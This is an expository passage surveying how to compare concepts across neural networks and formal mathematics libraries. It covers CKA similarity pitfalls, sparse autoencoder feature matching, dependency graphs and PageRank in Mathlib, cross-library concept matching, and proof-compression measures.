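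Real networks use several frequencies at once. If two networks each use five equally strong frequencies and share only one, the CKA between their arrangements of the numbers is 1/5. Multiplying the numbers by a single constant will not usually line up all five pairs of frequencies, but we can treat each frequency separately. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* does this by multiplying the numbers by the inverse of each neuron's frequency, so that every wave has frequency 1. After this step, neurons from three types of network that add modulo 59 looked alike. The researchers could do this because they already knew that the task was addition. Otherwise, they would have had to search for a relabelling, and 59 numbers have far too many possible relabellings to try.

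Simple changes to a network can also lower CKA without changing what it computes. Suppose two neurons vary independently and by equal amounts. One network contains ten copies of the first neuron and one of the second, and another contains one of the first and ten of the second. If each of the ten copies has a tenth of the original neuron's influence on the next layer, the networks give identical outputs, but their CKA is 20/101, or about 0.2. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that such copying can bring the score as close to zero as we like.

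Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the possible solutions for networks with two linear layers. Applying any invertible linear map to the middle layer and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the output unchanged. To show how far this freedom goes, they choose weights that make the activations form the outline of an elephant while the network still performs its task perfectly. They also prove that the freedom mostly disappears if the network has to tolerate small random errors in its weights. The best networks then all have the same table of similarities between inputs, apart from directions the training data never used.

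That result may explain why separately trained networks often look alike, but it would not settle the case of the circles. We can turn the first network into the second by reassigning its input and output symbols, without changing the size of any weight. The two networks therefore tolerate errors equally well, and training does not favor either.

### Similar geometry, different use

Conversely, two networks can represent numbers with the same geometry but compute different things. For example, one network might add modulo 5 and another subtract modulo 5, with both placing the numbers on a circle at frequency 1. The arrangements are identical, so CKA is 1. Braun and colleagues make the general point that changes to the layers after the one we examine can entirely change a network's function.

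Comparing geometry can also miss a whole calculation within a layer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input, an easy one that a weighted sum could answer and a hard one that it could not. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy answer accounted for more than half of the variation in activations and the hard answer for only about 5 per cent. When the researchers compared tables of similarities, the network looked very much like networks trained on the easy question alone and very unlike those trained on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard questions even looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy ones.

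CKA has the same bias towards the directions with the most variation. In an artificial example in *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the direction with the most variation reduced CKA with the original from 1 to 0.27. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) removed the directions with the least variation from the activations of BERT models and trained probes on what was left. CKA tracked the resulting loss of probe accuracy much worse than two other measures did. If a model represents "prime" along a direction with little variation, a high CKA with another network is almost no evidence that the other network represents it too.

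Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that two kinds of network for modular addition, once thought to use different algorithms, use the same one. Zhong and colleagues (2023) had argued that both kinds place numbers on circles, but that "clocks" then add the angles of two numbers, while "pizzas" add the two points as if they were arrows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined a published network of each kind and drew on statistics from many more. For one frequency in each published network, more than 99 per cent of the variation entering the first layer of neurons after attention lay in a flat disc, the shape that adding arrows produces.

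The matter is not settled. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the waves of an idealised clock explain 81 per cent of the variation in an idealised pizza, and vice versa, so a good fit to one is weak evidence against the other. A better test is whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs, as it should in a pizza. By that test, every network in the study behaved like a clock.

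A stricter definition of similarity would avoid some of these errors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measures what can be recovered about the input from each representation. By this definition, similar representations guarantee similar performance on any task that depends only on the input, but networks can perform similarly on one task without having similar representations. The guarantee covers what could be computed from the activations, which may differ from what the network does compute. For example, the networks that add and subtract both preserve everything about the numbers but compute different results from them.

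### Dictionaries of different sizes

Matching SAE features looks more promising, since a small feature counts as much as a large one. But it assumes that the dictionary depends on the network and not on the choices of whoever trained the SAE. Leask and colleagues tested a strong version of this assumption, that SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones).

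They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. For GPT-2, if a feature's cosine with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, adding it tended to improve the reconstruction, which means it carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the next smaller SAE. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match had a cosine of only about 0.3.

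Larger SAE dictionaries can contain features that add no information. Suppose a network represents "finite" and "group" along perpendicular directions. A small SAE can use one feature for each, but a larger one has room for a separate "finite group" feature halfway between them. Training will tend to produce this combined feature because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two.

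Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, which means many features may not be simple combinations. But the parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that larger dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones already contain.

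Leask and colleagues claim only that changing the size of an SAE is unlikely to find canonical features, not that such features cannot exist. They studied two fairly small models, and none of their tests concerned mathematical concepts. They also argue that a dictionary can be useful without being unique, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. Similarly, a plane has infinitely many pairs of coordinate axes, and mathematicians choose the pair that makes a calculation easy. Someone studying finite groups may well want a single feature for them, while someone studying finiteness in general would not.

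The comparison with axes has a limit, because any pair of axes describes the whole plane, but a small SAE leaves things out. If a feature for "subgroup" in one network has no match in another, the second network may lack the concept. Its SAE may also have been too small to include the concept, or large enough to split it into "normal subgroup", "cyclic subgroup" and others. Before concluding that the concept is missing, researchers should try SAEs of several sizes and look for groups of features as well as single ones.

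## Identifying a concept by its place in the dependency graph

Whether two sparse autoencoders share a feature depends partly on the size of their dictionaries. Concepts in a formal library are easier to compare, because software can extract the library's dependency graph. We can therefore ask whether a concept can be identified by its place in that graph, without its name. Work on this question concerns a concept's functional role in written mathematics, not how a network's activations represent it.

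### Reading dependencies from proofs

Lean expands every proof into a proof term, a complete expression for the kernel to check. The term names each definition and theorem it uses, so a program can read the dependencies from it. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that no natural number is less than itself. Its author cites one earlier fact, that *n* + 1 is never less than or equal to *n*. The proof term also names the general symbol "<" and the item that gives this symbol its meaning for natural numbers, so the theorem has three incoming arrows.

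Li and colleagues applied this method to the February 2026 version of Mathlib. The resulting graph has 308,129 declarations (the library's named definitions, theorems and similar items) and about 8.4 million arrows between them.

Alama, Mamane and Urban (2011), in *Dependencies in Formal Mathematics*, had already extracted dependencies from large libraries for two older proof assistants, Coq and Mizar. For Mizar, they included notation and automatic steps, and tried to find the smallest set of items that would still let the system verify a text. Alama (2011), in *mizar-items*, describes a brute-force method that hides information from Mizar piece by piece and tests whether it can still verify each item. An arrow in the resulting graph means that the check fails without the earlier item, whereas an arrow in Li and colleagues' graph means only that the proof term mentions it. Different extraction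 methods can therefore produce different graphs of the same mathematics.

### Statements and proofs

A theorem can depend on a concept through its statement, its proof or both. Euclid's lemma says that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Its statement uses the concept "prime", and its usual proof also uses "coprime", which describes two numbers whose only common positive divisor is 1. Another proof uses a smallest counterexample and doesn't need "coprime". If a library switched to that proof, the arrow from "coprime" to Euclid's lemma would disappear, although neither the concept nor the lemma had changed. Arrows from statements are more stable because they reflect what a theorem is about.

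In Mathlib, Li and colleagues found that 8.1 per cent of the arrows come only from statements, 43.9 per cent only from proofs and 48.0 per cent from both. But they count the body of a definition as part of the proofs. In Lean, the "statement" of `Nat.Prime` only identifies it as a property of natural numbers, and the body defines that property. Keeping only the arrows from statements would therefore remove the arrows between "prime" and the concepts used to define it.

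*TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by separating six kinds of arrow, with different labels for a declaration's signature, a definition's body and a theorem's proof. Its program extracted 388,105 declarations and 11.3 million arrows from 25 Lean projects, including Mathlib.

### Depth, descendants and PageRank

An item's depth is the number of arrows on the longest path to it from an item with no incoming arrows. Its descendants are all the items that rely on it, directly or through other items.

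PageRank is a measure of centrality that gives more weight to being used by important items. Imagine someone who starts at a random item and repeatedly moves to one of the items it uses, choosing among them at random. At each step there is a 15 per cent chance that they jump to a random item instead, and they always jump if the current item uses nothing. An item's PageRank is the proportion of time they spend there in the long run. For an item *v*, this gives

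PR(*v*) = *c* + 0.85 × Σ PR(*u*)/*k*(*u*),

where the sum runs over the items *u* that use *v*, *k*(*u*) is the number of items that *u* uses, and *c* accounts for the jumps. This treats all of an item's dependencies equally, although one could also weight them by how much they shorten proofs.

The table gives all three measures for a small graph of number theory. Unique factorisation is the theorem that every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order.

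| Item | Uses directly | Depth | Descendants | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | nothing | 0 | 6 | 0.294 |
| "Divides" | multiplication | 1 | 5 | 0.279 |
| "Prime" | "divides" | 2 | 3 | 0.140 |
| "Coprime" | "divides" | 2 | 2 | 0.092 |
| Euclid's lemma | "prime", "coprime" | 3 | 1 | 0.081 |
| Infinitude of primes | "prime", "divides" | 3 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Unique factorisation | Euclid's lemma, "prime" | 4 | 0 | 0.057 |

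"Prime" and "coprime" both have depth 2, because the longest path to each runs from multiplication through "divides". The descendants of "prime" are Euclid's lemma, unique factorisation and the infinitude of primes, while "coprime" has only the first two, so we can tell them apart without their names. No two of the seven items have the same combination of depth and descendants, so if another library contained the same graph under different names, we could match every item.

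PageRank also separates "prime" from "coprime", giving "prime" the higher score. "Coprime" receives a share only from Euclid's lemma, which uses two items and so passes half its score to each. With *c* = 0.057, the score of "coprime" is therefore 0.057 + 0.85 × 0.081/2 = 0.092. "Prime" receives the same share from Euclid's lemma, plus half the scores of the other two theorems.

A small change to the library can remove some of these differences. Suppose someone adds the Chinese remainder theorem, by which we can choose any remainders on division by two coprime numbers and find a whole number that has them. If the theorem uses "coprime" and "divides", "coprime" also has three descendants, and depth and number of descendants no longer distinguish it from "prime". PageRank still does, because three theorems use "prime" directly and only two use "coprime". The counts also depend on which arrows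 we include. In the original graph, Euclid's lemma uses "coprime" only in its proof. If we ignored arrows from proofs, "coprime" would have no descendants, while "prime" would keep all three.

Mathlib has far too many items for depth alone to identify them. For each ordinary definition, Lean stores a related number called its definitional height, which counts the layers of definitions beneath it. Raising a natural number to a power has height 3, because its definition uses multiplication, whose definition uses addition. Li and colleagues report heights of up to 60, with a median of 7. The 53,962 ordinary definitions therefore share at most 61 values, an average of nearly 900 definitions per value. Descendants would not distinguish all theorems either, because 44.8 per cent of theorems are not cited by anything else in the library and so have none.

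### Matching concepts between libraries

A more precise method compares the theorems that mention each concept. *Matching concepts across HOL libraries* (Gauthier and Kaliszyk, 2014) applies this method to the libraries of the proof assistants HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. These libraries can define the same concept very differently. For example, Isabelle/HOL builds the integers from pairs of natural numbers, while HOL Light treats them as a subset of the real numbers. But both libraries contain many of the same theorems about the integers.

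The program first rewrites the theorems in a standard form and replaces the names in them with blanks. The theorem *x* × *y* = *y* × *x* becomes *x* □ *y* = *y* □ *x*, as does *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*. Each pattern is a property a concept can have. The program then looks for pairs of concepts, one from each library, that share properties.

Sharing a rare property is better evidence that two concepts match than sharing a common one. In the scoring method that worked best, each shared property adds 1/(m × n) to the pair's score, where m and n are the numbers of concepts that have the property in the first and second libraries. Commutativity belongs to 25 concepts in HOL Light and 40 in HOL4, so sharing it adds 1/(25 × 40) = 0.001. A property that only one concept has in each library adds 1. The program then divides the total by a factor that grows with the number of properties the two concepts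 have, since concepts with many properties are more likely to share some by chance.

It then accepts the best pair whose types are compatible, gives both concepts the same new name, and recalculates the scores. Once it has matched 0 in the two libraries, for example, the pattern *x* □ △ = *x* becomes *x* □ 0 = *x*. Fewer operations fit the second pattern, so sharing it is stronger evidence for a match.

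Repeating this process improved the results. Between HOL Light and HOL4, the first wrong match was in 39th place when the program simply counted shared properties and ranked all pairs once. With the better score it moved to 88th place, and with repeated matching to 113th. Gauthier and Kaliszyk checked the best-ranked pairs by hand for all three combinations of libraries:

| Libraries | Correct before first error | Correct among pairs checked |
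|---|---|---|
| HOL Light and HOL4 | 112 | 177 of 203 |
| HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL | 65 | 109 of 131 |
| HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL | 55 | 78 of 98 |

They also matched 34 types, such as the type of integers, which brought the total to 398 correct pairs. These figures show that the top of the ranking was reliable, but they don't measure how many matches the program missed. The 177 correct pairs cover about a fifth of the 871 concepts in the HOL Light data, and nobody knows how many of the others have a counterpart in HOL4.

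The method can distinguish concepts that share much of their structure. Integers and square matrices both form rings, systems with addition and multiplication that obey many of the usual laws. But all three libraries contain a theorem that every integer is a natural number or the negative of one, which is not true of matrices. This theorem and other properties found only in the integers let the program match the integers correctly.

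The method works less well when one library has no separate item for a concept. *Sharing HOL4 and HOL Light proof knowledge* (2015) reports that the method could not match HOL Light's complex numbers with those in HOL4, which represents them as pairs of real numbers. HOL4 also uses pairs of real numbers for other purposes, so their position in its graph reflects several roles.

Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2017), in *Aligning Concepts across Proof Assistant Libraries*, partly address this by treating frequently repeated expressions as concepts, even if they are unnamed. They extended the method to Coq, Matita and Mizar, which have different logical foundations, and found hundreds of equivalent concepts and thousands of highly similar ones. But the theorems *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* × 1 = *x* have the same form, so they pair addition with multiplication and 0 with 1, which are similar but different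 concepts. A further step is needed to decide which pairs represent the same concept.

The method does not use proofs, so replacing one proof with another does not change its result. It captures more of a concept's functional role than depth does, because it includes how the concept relates to its neighbours, but it leaves out which proofs rely on the concept.

### Dependency graphs for ordinary papers

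Most mathematics is not in a formal library. Kurgan and colleagues also built a graph of 11.7 million statements from mathematics preprints, with 18.3 million proposed dependencies. Some dependencies come from explicit references, some from phrases and nearby references in the text, and some from a language model that traced where each piece of notation was defined. On 500 papers, a second language model accepted 98.8 per cent of the dependencies from explicit references, 76.6 per cent of those from the text and 42.7 per cent of those from notation. It confirmed 9,855 dependencies and proposed another 6,372 that the extractors had missed. Depths and descendant counts from this graph would therefore be much less reliable than those from Lean.

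TheoremGraph links Lean declarations to statements in papers by comparing summaries of them, rather than their positions in the dependency graph. A language model writes a short summary of each item, and a program pairs each declaration with the paper statement whose summary is closest in meaning. Another model judged the roughly 100,800 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8 and accepted 47,952, counting generalisations and special cases as matches. Comparing summaries is closer to matching by words than by functional role.

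Kurgan and colleagues found that the graph made little difference to how well the system could find declarations from descriptions. Adding the items each search result uses raised the proportion of searches with the right answer in the top ten from 76.7 to 77.5 per cent. In a harder test, the system had to find the lemmas a proof would need. Settings that improved the first task lowered recall on this one from 22.4 to 16.5 per cent. Kurgan and colleagues point out that a theorem and the lemmas in its proof may share no vocabulary.

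*ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) makes graphs of individual proofs so that people can compare the arguments. It uses a language model to divide each document into claims and steps, and it distinguishes using a result or definition from mentioning it as context. It then proposes matches between two documents. The model that proposes the matches is given descriptions of the claims and steps but not the arrows connecting them, although reviewers can inspect both.

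In one demonstration, Claude wrote a proof that there are infinitely many primes and Gemini rewrote it from an outline. ProofDiff matched the lemmas, the theorems and their proofs, but found no counterpart for the first document's explicit definition of "prime". A graph made from prose may have no item for a concept that the argument uses without defining. When ProofDiff compared two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that use different methods, only the matches for the shared definition and the theorem passed the confidence threshold for display. Tsafrir and colleagues tested four pairs of proofs and checked the matches themselves, so these examples show what the system can do but don't measure how often it succeeds.

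### What AI and human proofs cite

If AI systems cite different premises than humans do when proving the same theorems, the same concept will have a different position in the AI dependency graph. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, from November 2026, tests whether they do, using the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs came from three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and one each of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions (Euclid's general axioms) and earlier propositions it could cite, but not the human proof. The paper compares the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

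The Jaccard similarity of two proofs is the number of items that both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B, C and D and another cites C, D, E and F, their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. The similarity averaged about 0.68 between the three Opus runs but only 0.37 between those runs and the human proofs. Proofs by different models were also generally more similar to each other than to human proofs.

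Part of this gap comes from how people and models record their citations. The models had to list everything they used, whereas the *Elements* leaves many definitions and axioms unstated. An AI judge found that 68 per cent of the Opus proofs took the same route as the human proof but cited items at a different level of detail. About 27 per cent took a different route, and fewer than 5 per cent cited exactly the same items. The study has no second set of human proofs, so we don't know how similar two human authors' citations would be.

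The models still seem to rely more on early material. About 40 per cent of the Opus citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 per cent of the human citations. The models also cited more distant propositions than the humans did. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect. In an extreme case, Proposition 5.18, a result about ratios, the human proof cites three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of equal ratios. The two proofs share no citations.

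Human and AI proofs often draw on the same material at different levels. For propositions where Opus took a different route, 47 per cent of the items that only its proof cited were among the direct or indirect sources of the human proof. If a human proof uses a lemma and the AI proof uses the definition behind it instead, the theorem descends from the definition in both graphs but from the lemma only in the human graph. Descendant counts should therefore vary less between the two graphs for basic concepts than for intermediate results, though the study does not measure this.

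### Reorganised libraries and automatic steps

A concept's position can change even when the concept does not. In the small graph, "prime" has depth 2 because its definition uses "divides". We could also define a prime as a number above 1 that is not a product of two smaller whole numbers. This definition gives the same numbers but uses only multiplication (and the order of the numbers, which the graph leaves out), so "prime" moves to depth 1. It keeps its three descendants, while "divides" loses one. Splitting a long proof into lemmas can also add depth to everything that depends on it.

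Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, shows that refining a graph in this way can change its depth. Park concludes that such measures describe how an argument is represented, not the difficulty or importance of the theorem. Two libraries are therefore comparable only if their graphs use similar rules for what counts as an item and a dependency.

Moving declarations between files changes the graph of files, but does not by itself change the arrows between declarations. Li and colleagues found a depth of 153 for Mathlib's files and 84 for its declarations. They attribute the difference to imports, which make a whole file depend on another even when it uses only a few of the other file's items. We can therefore learn little about the role of one concept from a graph of files.

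Li and colleagues estimate that Lean adds 74.2 per cent of Mathlib's arrows automatically. For example, when someone writes *a* + 0 = *a*, Lean works out which addition and which zero they mean and inserts references to the relevant items. The declaration with the most direct uses (89,936) interprets numerals such as 0 and 1. The trivial fact that everything equals itself comes second, while the Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top 100. A high count may therefore reflect how Lean works more than how important a concept is in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest using only the explicit arrows to better approximate what Mathlib's contributors intended.

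Lean's `simp` command can still change the arrows. It searches a collection of marked facts for ways to simplify an expression, and 40,223 declarations in Mathlib carry the mark. If someone adds another, `simp` may find a different proof with different dependencies. The graph can also miss dependencies. To check a proof, the kernel may have to unfold a chain of definitions that do not appear in the proof term, and changing one of them could break the proof even though no arrow connects the two.

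### Duals

Some concepts cannot be told apart even with a complete and stable graph. In an ordered set, the meet of two elements is the largest element below both, and their join is the smallest element above both. If we order the positive whole numbers by divisibility, so that 2 is below 6, the meet of 4 and 6 is their greatest common divisor, 2, and their join is their least common multiple, 12. Reversing the order exchanges meets and joins, so every general theorem about one of these dual concepts has a counterpart about the other.

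Suppose a library develops the theory of meets and joins in parallel, with matching definitions, theorems and proofs. Swapping the two halves leaves the dependency graph unchanged, so meet and join have the same depth, number of descendants and PageRank, and no other measure based only on the arrows can distinguish them.

Comparing the properties of meet and join does not immediately distinguish them, because both are commutative and associative, and both give *x* when applied to *x* and *x*. The meet of *x* and *y* is below *x* and their join is above it, but this helps only if we know which symbol means "below". A program that matched "below" in one library with "above" in another could match every meet with a join, and all the general theorems would still be true after translation. The networks that added with different frequencies had the same ambiguity, since relabelling the numbers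 preserved every sum.

Other parts of a library may break the symmetry. Two numbers are coprime when their greatest common divisor is 1, a condition with many uses. The corresponding condition on the least common multiple is useless because it holds only when both numbers are 1. The greatest common divisor and the least common multiple will therefore probably have different positions in a library that includes number theory, but a library of pure order theory may contain nothing that distinguishes meet from join.

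Nobody seems to have measured how often duals have the same position in a real library. Li and colleagues report a related case, in which Lean automatically makes an additive copy of a theorem about multiplication. Mathlib contains 18,659 of these pairs. Mathematicians usually regard a group written with × and one written with + as instances of the same concept, so matching them is reasonable in general group theory. In a ring, however, addition and multiplication are different operations, and the law *a* × (*b* + *c*) = *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* distinguishes them because it fails if we swap the symbols. We therefore can't tell from similar positions alone whether we have found one concept in two notations or two different concepts.

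A little information from outside the graph can resolve this. Before running their program, Gauthier and Kaliszyk matched the basic logical symbols by hand, including "and" and "or", which are duals. To tell meet from join, one would only need to identify the symbol for "below" in each library, using its name or a known example such as 2 being below 6.

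## Measuring how much a concept shortens proofs

A dependency graph records that a theorem uses a concept, but not how much work the concept saves. The arrow looks the same whether the concept replaces one line of the proof or a hundred pages. Proof compression measures the difference in length. We add up the lengths of all the definitions, statements and proofs in a body of mathematics when the concept is unavailable, then subtract the total when it is available:

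saving = *L*(without) − *L*(with).

The total length with the concept includes its definition, so the saving can be negative if few proofs use the concept. Researchers have measured these savings in written proofs and programs, but not in neural network activations.

### When a concept pays for itself

Suppose an argument of 40 symbols occurs 12 times in a library. Writing it out every time takes 480 symbols. If we state it once as a lemma, with a 5-symbol header, and cite it with 3 symbols each time, the total is 45 + 36 = 81 symbols, a saving of 399. If the argument occurs only once, the lemma takes 48 symbols instead of 40. With two uses, the lemma is already shorter, at 51 symbols instead of 80.

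For an argument of *s* symbols that occurs *n* times, with a header of *h* symbols and citations of *c* symbols, the saving is

*n*(*s* − *c*) − (*s* + *h*).

A short argument has to recur more often for a lemma to make up for the length it adds. If adding and citing the lemma take the same number of symbols as before, a lemma that replaces 4 symbols saves only one symbol per use and does not make up for its added length until the tenth use.

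Definitions that use other definitions can save far more. Writing out *x*¹⁰²⁴ as a product takes 1,024 symbols, ignoring multiplication signs. With repeated squaring, we define *a*₁ = *x* · *x*, then *a*₂ = *a*₁ · *a*₁, and so on up to *a*₁₀, which equals *x*¹⁰²⁴. Each definition has a name and two factors, so all ten take 30 symbols. Ten more definitions bring the total to 60 symbols and give a product that would take 1,048,576 symbols to write out.

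The savings from nested definitions don't simply add up, because how much each one saves depends on which others are available. If we remove *a*₅ by writing *a*₄ · *a*₄ wherever it occurs, we save the 3 symbols of its definition and add 2 to the definition of *a*₆, so the total falls from 30 to 29. Removing any other one of the first nine definitions also saves 1 symbol, but removing all the definitions brings us back to 1,024. If we instead remove every second definition, starting with the first, five remain, each with a name and four factors, and the total is 25. Removing any of the first four of these would then add 7 symbols.

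### Strings with and without order

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that nested definitions distinguish the mathematics people value from valid deductions in general. They model a deduction as a string of primitive symbols, and a definition, lemma or theorem as a macro, a name that stands for a string. Given a set of macros and a number *s*, their expansion function gives the largest *r* such that we can write every string of up to *r* primitive symbols using at most *s* symbols and macros.

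The results depend on whether the order of the symbols matters. If it doesn't, and there is only one primitive symbol, a string is a whole number. Macros for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on work like decimal notation. Every number below 1,000 needs at most 27 symbols (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones), and with five macros every number below a million needs at most 54. Doubling the number of symbols used roughly squares the range.

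If order matters, a small set of macros shortens strings much less. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 zeros and ones. A million macros can form only about 10³⁰⁰ sequences of up to 50 macros, so most of the strings need more than 50 and are shortened less than twentyfold. Aksenov and colleagues prove that when the number of macros of each length grows only as a power of that length, the reach grows at most in proportion to *s*. Faster growth requires exponentially many macros. They propose the order-free model for human mathematics and a version of the ordered one for formal deduction as a whole.

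### Unfolding Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues compared these models with the October 2025 version of Mathlib, which gave them a graph of about 464,000 items. An item's wrapped length is the number of tokens in its Lean source. Its unwrapped length is the number of tokens after every reference has been expanded, again and again, until only primitives from Lean's core remain. If a theorem cites one item of unwrapped length 100 three times and another of length 50 twice, its unwrapped length is 400.

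The typical unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level of depth, up to a depth of about 300, while the typical wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens. Mathlib therefore resembles repeated squaring, in which every layer takes the same amount of text to write and doubles the length of the expanded text. The longest item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives its original length as about 600 lines.

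These measurements fit the order-free model better than the ordered one, but not perfectly. In the order-free model, every macro has about the same wrapped length, since each power of ten is ten copies of the one before. But in Mathlib, items with longer source texts tend to unwrap to longer strings, by a factor of about 16 for every ten extra tokens. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes macros with ordinary elements, which would follow such a pattern in the model. They have not worked out which items are the macros and call this a central problem.

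In one attempt, they counted as macros only the items that define types and properties, such as `Nat.Prime`, and found that these provided little compression. Most of the shortening in Mathlib therefore seems to come from other items, including lemmas and theorems. To measure how much the concept "prime" shortens proofs, we would have to count the lemmas about primes along with the definition.

### Scores for single items

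Aksenov and colleagues propose two measures for an individual item. Reductive compression is the unwrapped length of the item's statement and proof divided by their wrapped length. Deductive compression is the proof's wrapped length divided by the statement's wrapped length. A theorem with a 10-token statement and a 90-token proof that together unwrap to a million primitives would have a reductive compression of 10,000 and a deductive compression of 9.

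Neither score measures how much an item shortens other statements or proofs. The Mathlib abbreviation `isOpenMap_proj` has 7 tokens and unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ primitives, so its reductive compression is enormous, but that compression comes from the items it builds on. Aksenov and colleagues accept that such abbreviations contribute little themselves. They also show how to inflate deductive compression, using the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. For some enormous values of *k*, the statement is still short, but the length of any proof is at least on the order of √*k*. There is one such theorem for every *k*, and few people would find most of them interesting.

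To give items credit for their use, Aksenov and colleagues combine the two scores and use the result in PageRank. The chance that the imaginary walker's random jump lands on an item is now proportional to the item's combined score. Between jumps, the walker is more likely to move to items that the current one cites more often. An item therefore ranks highly if it has a high score or highly ranked items rely on it. Aksenov and colleagues define this ranking but do not report one for Mathlib.

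Barkeshli and colleagues define the efficiency of a theorem *P* as

*E*(*P*) = *m*(*P*)/*l*(*P*),

where *l*(*P*) is the length of its shortest statement and *m*(*P*) is the smallest total length of the statements in any proof of it. If a theorem takes 20 symbols to state and the statements in its simplest proof add up to 2,000, its efficiency is 100. Efficiency resembles deductive compression but uses the best possible proof instead of the one in the library. No program can compute it over all possible proofs in a rich formal system, though one can over a finite part of mathematics.

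Barkeshli and colleagues also discuss a measure of what a new abstraction *A* does for a whole collection *C* of definitions:

*U*(*A*) = cost(*C*) − cost(*A*) − cost(*C* rewritten using *A*).

For the 40-symbol argument this is 480 − 45 − 36 = 399, the same as its proof compression. The measure comes from Stitch, a program that finds reusable functions in other programs.

They point out that every new abstraction also gives a prover more options to consider, which this formula doesn't account for. If a proof has six steps and there are 10 options at each, a brute-force search has a million sequences to try. Suppose a new concept raises the number of options to 11 but shortens the proof to five steps. The number of sequences then falls to 161,051. But for a six-step proof that the concept does not shorten, it rises to 1,771,561.

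### Human and machine lemmas in Metamath

Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, treat the Metamath library set.mm as a compressed file. Apart from axioms, its proofs use only two basic rules. One derives *B* from *A* and "*A* implies *B*", and the other introduces "for every". A fully expanded proof is therefore a tree with axioms at its leaves. A theorem in the library abbreviates a piece of such a tree, sometimes with gaps to fill in. For example, *f*(*g*(*h*(*a*)), *g*(*h*(*b*))) contains the pattern *g*(*h*(_)) twice. Calling this pattern *p* shortens the expression to *f*(*p*(*a*), *p*(*b*)).

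They measure size by counting the links in all the trees. A theorem's save-value is the amount by which the library grows if we delete the theorem and insert its proof wherever other proofs cite it. For a proof of size *s* with *k* gaps, each occurring once, and *n* citations, the save-value is *n*(*s* − *k*) − *s*. This is the earlier formula without the header term. With *s* = 40 and *k* = 3, the save-value is 404 for twelve citations and −3 for one.

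Wernhard and Zombori calculated save-values for the first 60 per cent of set.mm, which has 27,233 theorems. Of the theorems that other proofs cite, 12 per cent had negative values and 10 per cent had a value of zero. Theorems cited only once probably account for most of these, since they hardly ever save anything by this measure. Wernhard and Zombori suggest that the theorems with a value of zero serve to break up long proofs, but they leave open what purpose those with negative values serve.

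They also compared human and machine lemmas on 17 theorems of elementary logic and set theory, including their complete proofs. A program called TreeRePair repeatedly finds a common pair of neighbouring symbols in the expanded trees and gives it a name, then deletes the names that save nothing. Further steps merge similar lemmas.

| Version of the 17 proofs | Size |
|---|---|
| Fully expanded | about 5 × 10²² |
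| Repeated subproofs named, but no lemmas with gaps | 21,472 |
| Lemmas found by machine | 3,017 |
| Lemmas from set.mm | 2,302 |
| Lemmas from set.mm, compressed further by machine | 1,831 |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from naming repeated subproofs. Lemmas with gaps then reduce the size by another factor of seven to nine. Mathlib's 10¹⁰⁴ is also a fully expanded length, so much of it is probably repetition that a writer could avoid by numbering steps and referring back to them. The second row of the table is a fairer baseline for judging concepts.

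The machine's version was about 30 per cent larger than the human one. TreeRePair is not designed to find the smallest possible result, so a better program might match the human version. The program also rediscovered some human work, since 34 per cent of its formulas were already in set.mm. But the comparison covered only the 17 theorems, from a list of 44, that the program could expand and compress in under a minute. The result might differ for more advanced mathematics.

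Wernhard and Zombori then compressed the human proofs topic by topic, keeping every original theorem. This reduced the total size by 7 per cent, and the size of individual topics by 4 to 30 per cent. The number of theorems and lemmas rose from 26,720 to 37,482. The rewritten proofs used many of the new lemmas only a few times, but in every topic they used some heavily.

### Learning reusable lemmas and functions

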